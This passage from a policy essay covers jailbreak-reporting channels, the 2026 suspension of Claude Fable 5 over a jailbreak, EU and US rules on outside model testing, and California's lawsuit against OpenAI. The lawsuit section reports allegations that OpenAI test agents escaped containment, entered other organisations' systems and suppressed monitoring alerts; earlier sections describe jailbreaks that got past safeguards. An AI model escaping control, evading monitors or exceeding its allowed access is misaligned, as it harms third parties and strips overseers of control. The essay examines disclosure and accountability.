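The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question stops the process and sends the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The sample answers are yes, yes and no. The first answer is debatable, since the researchers found the flaw through testing and the main harm was to OpenAI's secrecy. Two people could answer it differently and then get different follow-up questions.

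Next, the reporter identifies the model, describes the flaw and rates it. In the sample, the severity is high and the prevalence is uncommon. Under policy violations, the reporter writes that the method may break OpenAI's terms against reverse engineering. Without a safe harbour, this entry could be used as evidence against the reporter.

The reporter then chooses the recipients and gives a planned publication date. In the sample, the reporter sends the report to OpenAI and a general flaw database and plans to publish within 30 days. A coordinator might ask for more time and would need to notice that the same flaw affected Google. In the real case, the researchers told the affected companies privately, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services before the findings were published in March 2024.

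After a repair, the researcher should repeat the original test, which they can do only if the company has not closed their account. FLARE-AI can't guarantee any of these later steps. The tool was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it on 1 July.

### Where to report a jailbreak in 2026

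Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current systems for reporting jailbreaks do not work. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from better channels. But much of their argument relies on published programme rules that readers can check. The table summarises what they found in August 2026.

| Developer | Where to report a jailbreak | Main limits |
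|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme | Approved participants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | No payment; researchers coordinate publication dates with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Bounty programme | Approved participants only; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
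| Google | Feedback and legal forms inside the product | No way to describe the method and no promise to act |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No assurance of a reply |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Security programme excludes jailbreaks |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and had no way to find out whether anyone had read his email.

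A participant in a bounty programme who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the other companies. The participant also can't publish if the first company rejects the finding or takes too long to fix it. Some secrecy is necessary before a fix, but a confidentiality agreement that continues afterwards mostly protects the company's reputation.

Companies also grade the reports themselves, often against criteria they do not publish. They have a reason to understate the problems reported, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a company may avoid acknowledging a report because the record could help someone sue it later.

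Google argues that a disclosure programme isn't the right answer because repairing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They and Google can both be right, since blocking one method may not stop the next. But the need for long-term work isn't a reason to leave researchers with no way to describe a dangerous method to the people working on the problem.

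### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main recent example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Before the release, more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that the government had learned of a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got past some of the cybersecurity safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code to demonstrate an attack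 on one.

Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the software flaws as minor and previously known, and noted that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Later tests supported the company's view. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that every model tested could produce the same demonstration attack, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But this was Anthropic's account, and the company had a stake in the dispute, which had taken its best public model off the market.

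Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI on a fix. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the government lifted its controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

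The case is an imperfect example of the problems uninvited researchers face, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so its researchers had connections that a graduate student would lack. It also does not prove that the invited testers failed, since they had looked for a universal jailbreak and Amazon found a narrow one. It does show how a finding can be disputed when there is no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. The government treated this one as a national security emergency, and Anthropic considered it an edge case.

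Anthropic has since published a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its criteria include how easy a jailbreak is to discover, how easily someone could turn it into a tool, and how many new capabilities it unlocks, according to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's jailbreak would rate low on new capabilities.

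Anthropic also opened its cyber programme on HackerOne to anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement, and lets researchers report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see this as a response to government pressure, because Anthropic kept the stricter terms for biological and chemical weapons. Publishing a biological method is more dangerous, which could explain part of that difference, but it doesn't explain the ban on discussing fixed flaws.

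Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, publish their grading criteria and accept reports all year. Later, an independent clearing house would grade reports, warn every affected company and government at once, and pay researchers from a fund that the developers support. The clearing house would be an attractive target for thieves because its files would describe flaws that companies had not yet fixed. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally, but an organisation that grades reports and follows up on fixes would have to keep some records.

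The clearing house would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how serious they were and how long they took to fix. A safety datasheet could include the same figures, but it would also need to state how outsiders could report a jailbreak, because a company with no working reporting channel could truthfully list zero jailbreaks.

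## What laws and public pledges require

A developer may be able to leave jailbreaks out of its safety documents without breaking any law, but publishing a false figure might be illegal. The European Union and California already require the largest developers to write safety documents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice also expects outsiders to test the most capable models, with two exceptions. California and New York only require developers to report how much outsiders were involved.

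The table compares these laws with two California bills, as legislators proposed them in 2025, and with the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

| Instrument | Who must comply | What they must produce | When | Outside testing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations; the code binds only signatories | Safety framework and Model Report for the AI Office | Report due when the model goes on the EU market | Expected under the code, with exceptions | European Commission; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
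| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Public safety framework and transparency report | Report due by release; framework reviewed yearly | Reported only | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same developers | Documents similar to California's | From 1 January 2027 | Reported only | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
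| California's SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Developers that want certification | Evidence for a private certifying body | Before certification | Part of a voluntary scheme | No penalty for staying out, but no legal defence either |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 proposal) | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | Before auditing | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | A state agency takes complaints |
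| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls and a board committee | No legal deadline | An external auditor | No legal penalty |

Under California's SB 813, the attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could use the certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. This would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny without forcing them to. But the certifiers would compete for customers, and a lenient one might attract more of them, as lenient auditors did before the Enron scandal. The other Californian bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of auditors and a place to report their misconduct.

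President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding". Its signatories promise to appoint an auditor, who may check a company's controls without running its models. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four evaluators in November, so the pledge may have had some effect. However, the accord itself sets no penalty for a signatory that appoints an undemanding auditor.

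### When the EU code calls for outside testers

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document the work, but they can use their own staff. The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the EU's code of practice, which companies can decline to sign. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

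A signatory considers each systemic risk separately. The code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must run its own tests and also use independent external evaluators. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

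The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. For example, a company releasing a smaller version of an existing model may skip outside testing for biological weapons risks if the new version scores no higher on the relevant biology tests and the company understands the older model well enough to compare them. The company still needs outside testers for cyberattack risks if the smaller model is better at finding security flaws.

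The second exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could need this exception often, because there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. They could also create the shortage by offering terms that good evaluators refuse. The AI Office can look for this when it reads the company's justification in the Model Report.

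The code defines "appropriate" access as whatever is suitable and necessary for assessing the risk in question, so the depth of access varies by test. It can include a model's activations, gradients, log-probabilities and written reasoning, as well as the model version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant information and enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as a reference point for most tests.

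By that standard, a company would struggle to defend a one-week biology test in which the model refused every question. Testers who want to know whether a model writes convincing scam emails may need only ordinary queries. Many cases will fall between these two. The code also lets companies consider the security risks of deeper access. The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose would make the requirement more predictable, but they have no legal force.

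After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wanted, but it protects people whom the company has accepted under its own published criteria, so researchers it has not accepted may still have no protection.

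The public gets less information under the code than the AI Office does. Companies must publish a summary of the Model Report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### The Commission's powers since 2 August 2026

Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and fine companies that refuse or give misleading answers. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluations can use the model's ordinary interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

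The Commission may order such an evaluation if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists is one likely reason. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

METR and Redwood lacked these powers when they investigated OpenAI in August on the company's terms. A developer with a yearly turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for refusing access. But developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers may also not cover a model that an American company uses only internally, because it never goes on the EU market.

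### Why SB 53 is a duty to report

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one, including basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The law firm ZwillGen says developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose whether third-party evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

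Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), describes the item on outsiders as the "involvement of third-party evaluators (if any)". The words "if any" mean that a company must report outside testing but doesn't have to arrange it. A company that hired nobody could comply by writing "No third-party evaluators took part", and one that gave a single evaluator three days with a finished model could comply by saying so. The act sets no minimum for testers' time, access or independence.

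A company's own promises can still create a duty to test. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. A company whose framework promises outside testing for every major model would break the law if it skipped a test. But the company decides what to promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise against promising much. The company can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

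An earlier version of California's bill required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The delay was meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, a check that might not have involved testing the models. The final act does not require these audits.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will struggle to enforce SB 53 without outside verification, except in fairly egregious cases. It quotes a report on frontier AI policy written for California, which used the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence. The argument is strong for test results, because the attorney general may learn of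 a misreported score only from an employee or an accident. SB 53 does protect employees who report safety violations, according to the California Legislature's analysis, which makes a report from an employee more likely.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the act with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. The California Legislature had a narrower aim, writing in the act itself, *California SB 53* (2025), that it intended "to create more transparency" and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

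The act covers some of what happens before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't receive these summaries.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The attack might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk and excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI and the state could reasonably disagree about whether the attack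 was a critical safety incident.

### How a safety claim can create liability

A company can become liable for a safety claim that no law required it to make. US regulators established this principle with privacy policies. In 1998, the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of misleading users about what it did with their information. The Commission treated the company's inaccurate privacy notice as a deceptive practice, even though no general federal law required GeoCities to post one. GeoCities settled. Similarly, a company that publicly promised an outside auditor under the White House accord and never appointed one might have to answer to a consumer protection agency, although the accord itself is unenforceable.

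SB 53, which is specific to AI, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage them. It also prohibits large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would protect a company that honestly published a test result and later found an error, but not one that hid a contrary result.

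In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework, and that the framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have applied them.

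OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But Fortune reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. If a company explains its rule only when it releases the model, outsiders have no fixed standard to check it against, even if its interpretation is sincere.

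Liability can also make safety documents vaguer. "We take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove, while "staff monitor every test around the clock" can be checked against a rota. A good datasheet would contain many checkable statements, so a company's lawyers may prefer to publish as few of them as possible. Compulsory fields limit this, and the good-faith exemption makes it less risky for a company to fill them in honestly.

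### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His claims are allegations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

The suit has two legal grounds, neither directly under SB 53. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. For a misleading statement, the state only has to show that it was likely to deceive the public, not that a customer relied on it.

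The second ground is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. This claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so the company could lose the case even if it wins the argument about its statements.

The allegations about safety statements in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* matter most for datasheets. California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. He says the company instead broke its own internal policies, removed safeguards during tests, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

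OpenAI has acknowledged that it missed early signals, which supports the last of these points. But missing them does not prove that OpenAI's descriptions of its monitoring were false when it published them. The state's case would be much stronger if internal records showed that staff knew about the weaknesses while the company was giving assurances. Bonta complains that OpenAI has not handed over enough to settle such questions. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

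Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents in the press release about the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). In the complaint, he describes them as more than 80 occasions during testing on which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents. International Business Times UK points out that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were serious without the details that Bonta says the company has withheld.

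OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. He cited the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also promised to keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide safety standards.

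The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* also reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. Both may influence what a court orders, but they came after the statements Bonta calls misleading.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, he cites the company's statement in October that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing bad news exposes them to lawsuits. A legal duty to publish would weaken the incentive to stay silent, because a company could no longer protect itself that way.

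The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. The total could be far higher if a court counted each misleading communication as a violation. California's courts counted violations this way in a case about pelvic mesh implants and upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could still matter more than the money.

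Other states have made similar arguments about OpenAI's products. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. By November, at least eight states were suing over harm they attribute to the chatbot. California's case extends the argument from a product on sale to tests of models customers had never used.

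### The federal order and the bills in Congress

The federal government has asked developers for early access but has not required it. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. It encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

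Thirty days of early access include about 21 working days, just enough for the 20-day evaluation that the EU code treats as a reference. Ninety days would have left time to test a fix as well. But not all early access is used to evaluate the model for the public. A power company, for example, might use it to find weaknesses in its own network.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). It places little burden on them, since they can decline a request and already share models with CAISI. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that supports the order. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell what the government tests, how long it has or what it does with a bad result.

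The FRONTIER Act is a bill and binds nobody unless Congress passes it. Supporters present it as a way to bring independent expertise into AI safety. The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft on Representative Lori Trahan's U.S. House website.

On 24 September, Bonta and 24 other attorneys general demanded that Congress establish mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts whom regulators select and direct. Developers would no longer control who tests their models. Investigators of serious incidents would have direct access to company records and would publish their findings.

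### Whether federal law should replace state law

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws. Its March 2026 policy framework proposed national rules without a new regulator, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). In December 2025, Trump had already ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court removes them.

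The best argument for a single federal law is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If fifty legislatures each defined "frontier model" differently and required a different report, developers' safety staff would spend their time reformatting reports. The federal government also has classified knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons that state agencies lack, and only it can negotiate with other countries. A single national test by CAISI would be cheaper than several state tests and might be better.

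So far, the burden of conflicting laws looks small. New York amended its act to follow California's closely, and a developer could probably meet most requirements of both laws with one framework and one system card. In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat companies that signed the EU code or worked with CAISI as compliant with state rules. That would reduce duplicate paperwork, but a company could work with CAISI without publishing a safety report.

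Opponents of replacing state laws with a federal law worry that Congress would remove state duties without creating stronger ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to using SB 53 as the national standard partly for this reason. A national copy of SB 53 would extend its reporting rules to the whole country, but it could also stop states from requiring the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. The attorneys general therefore want a federal minimum that lets states go further. Developers would object that a minimum doesn't give them the single set of rules they asked for.

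Replacing the states' reporting rules with a federal law might be a fair exchange if the law gave a regulator the power to choose testers, inspect records and publish results. If it relied on voluntary access for 30 days, the public would lose documents it now receives. Under SB 53, California can already let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Congress could use the same test for safety documents and outside evaluations.

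The wording of any override would also affect lawsuits. Bonta sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that apply to every business in California. A federal statute that replaced state rules on AI safety reports might not affect such suits, but one that barred all state regulation of AI development would give OpenAI a new defence.
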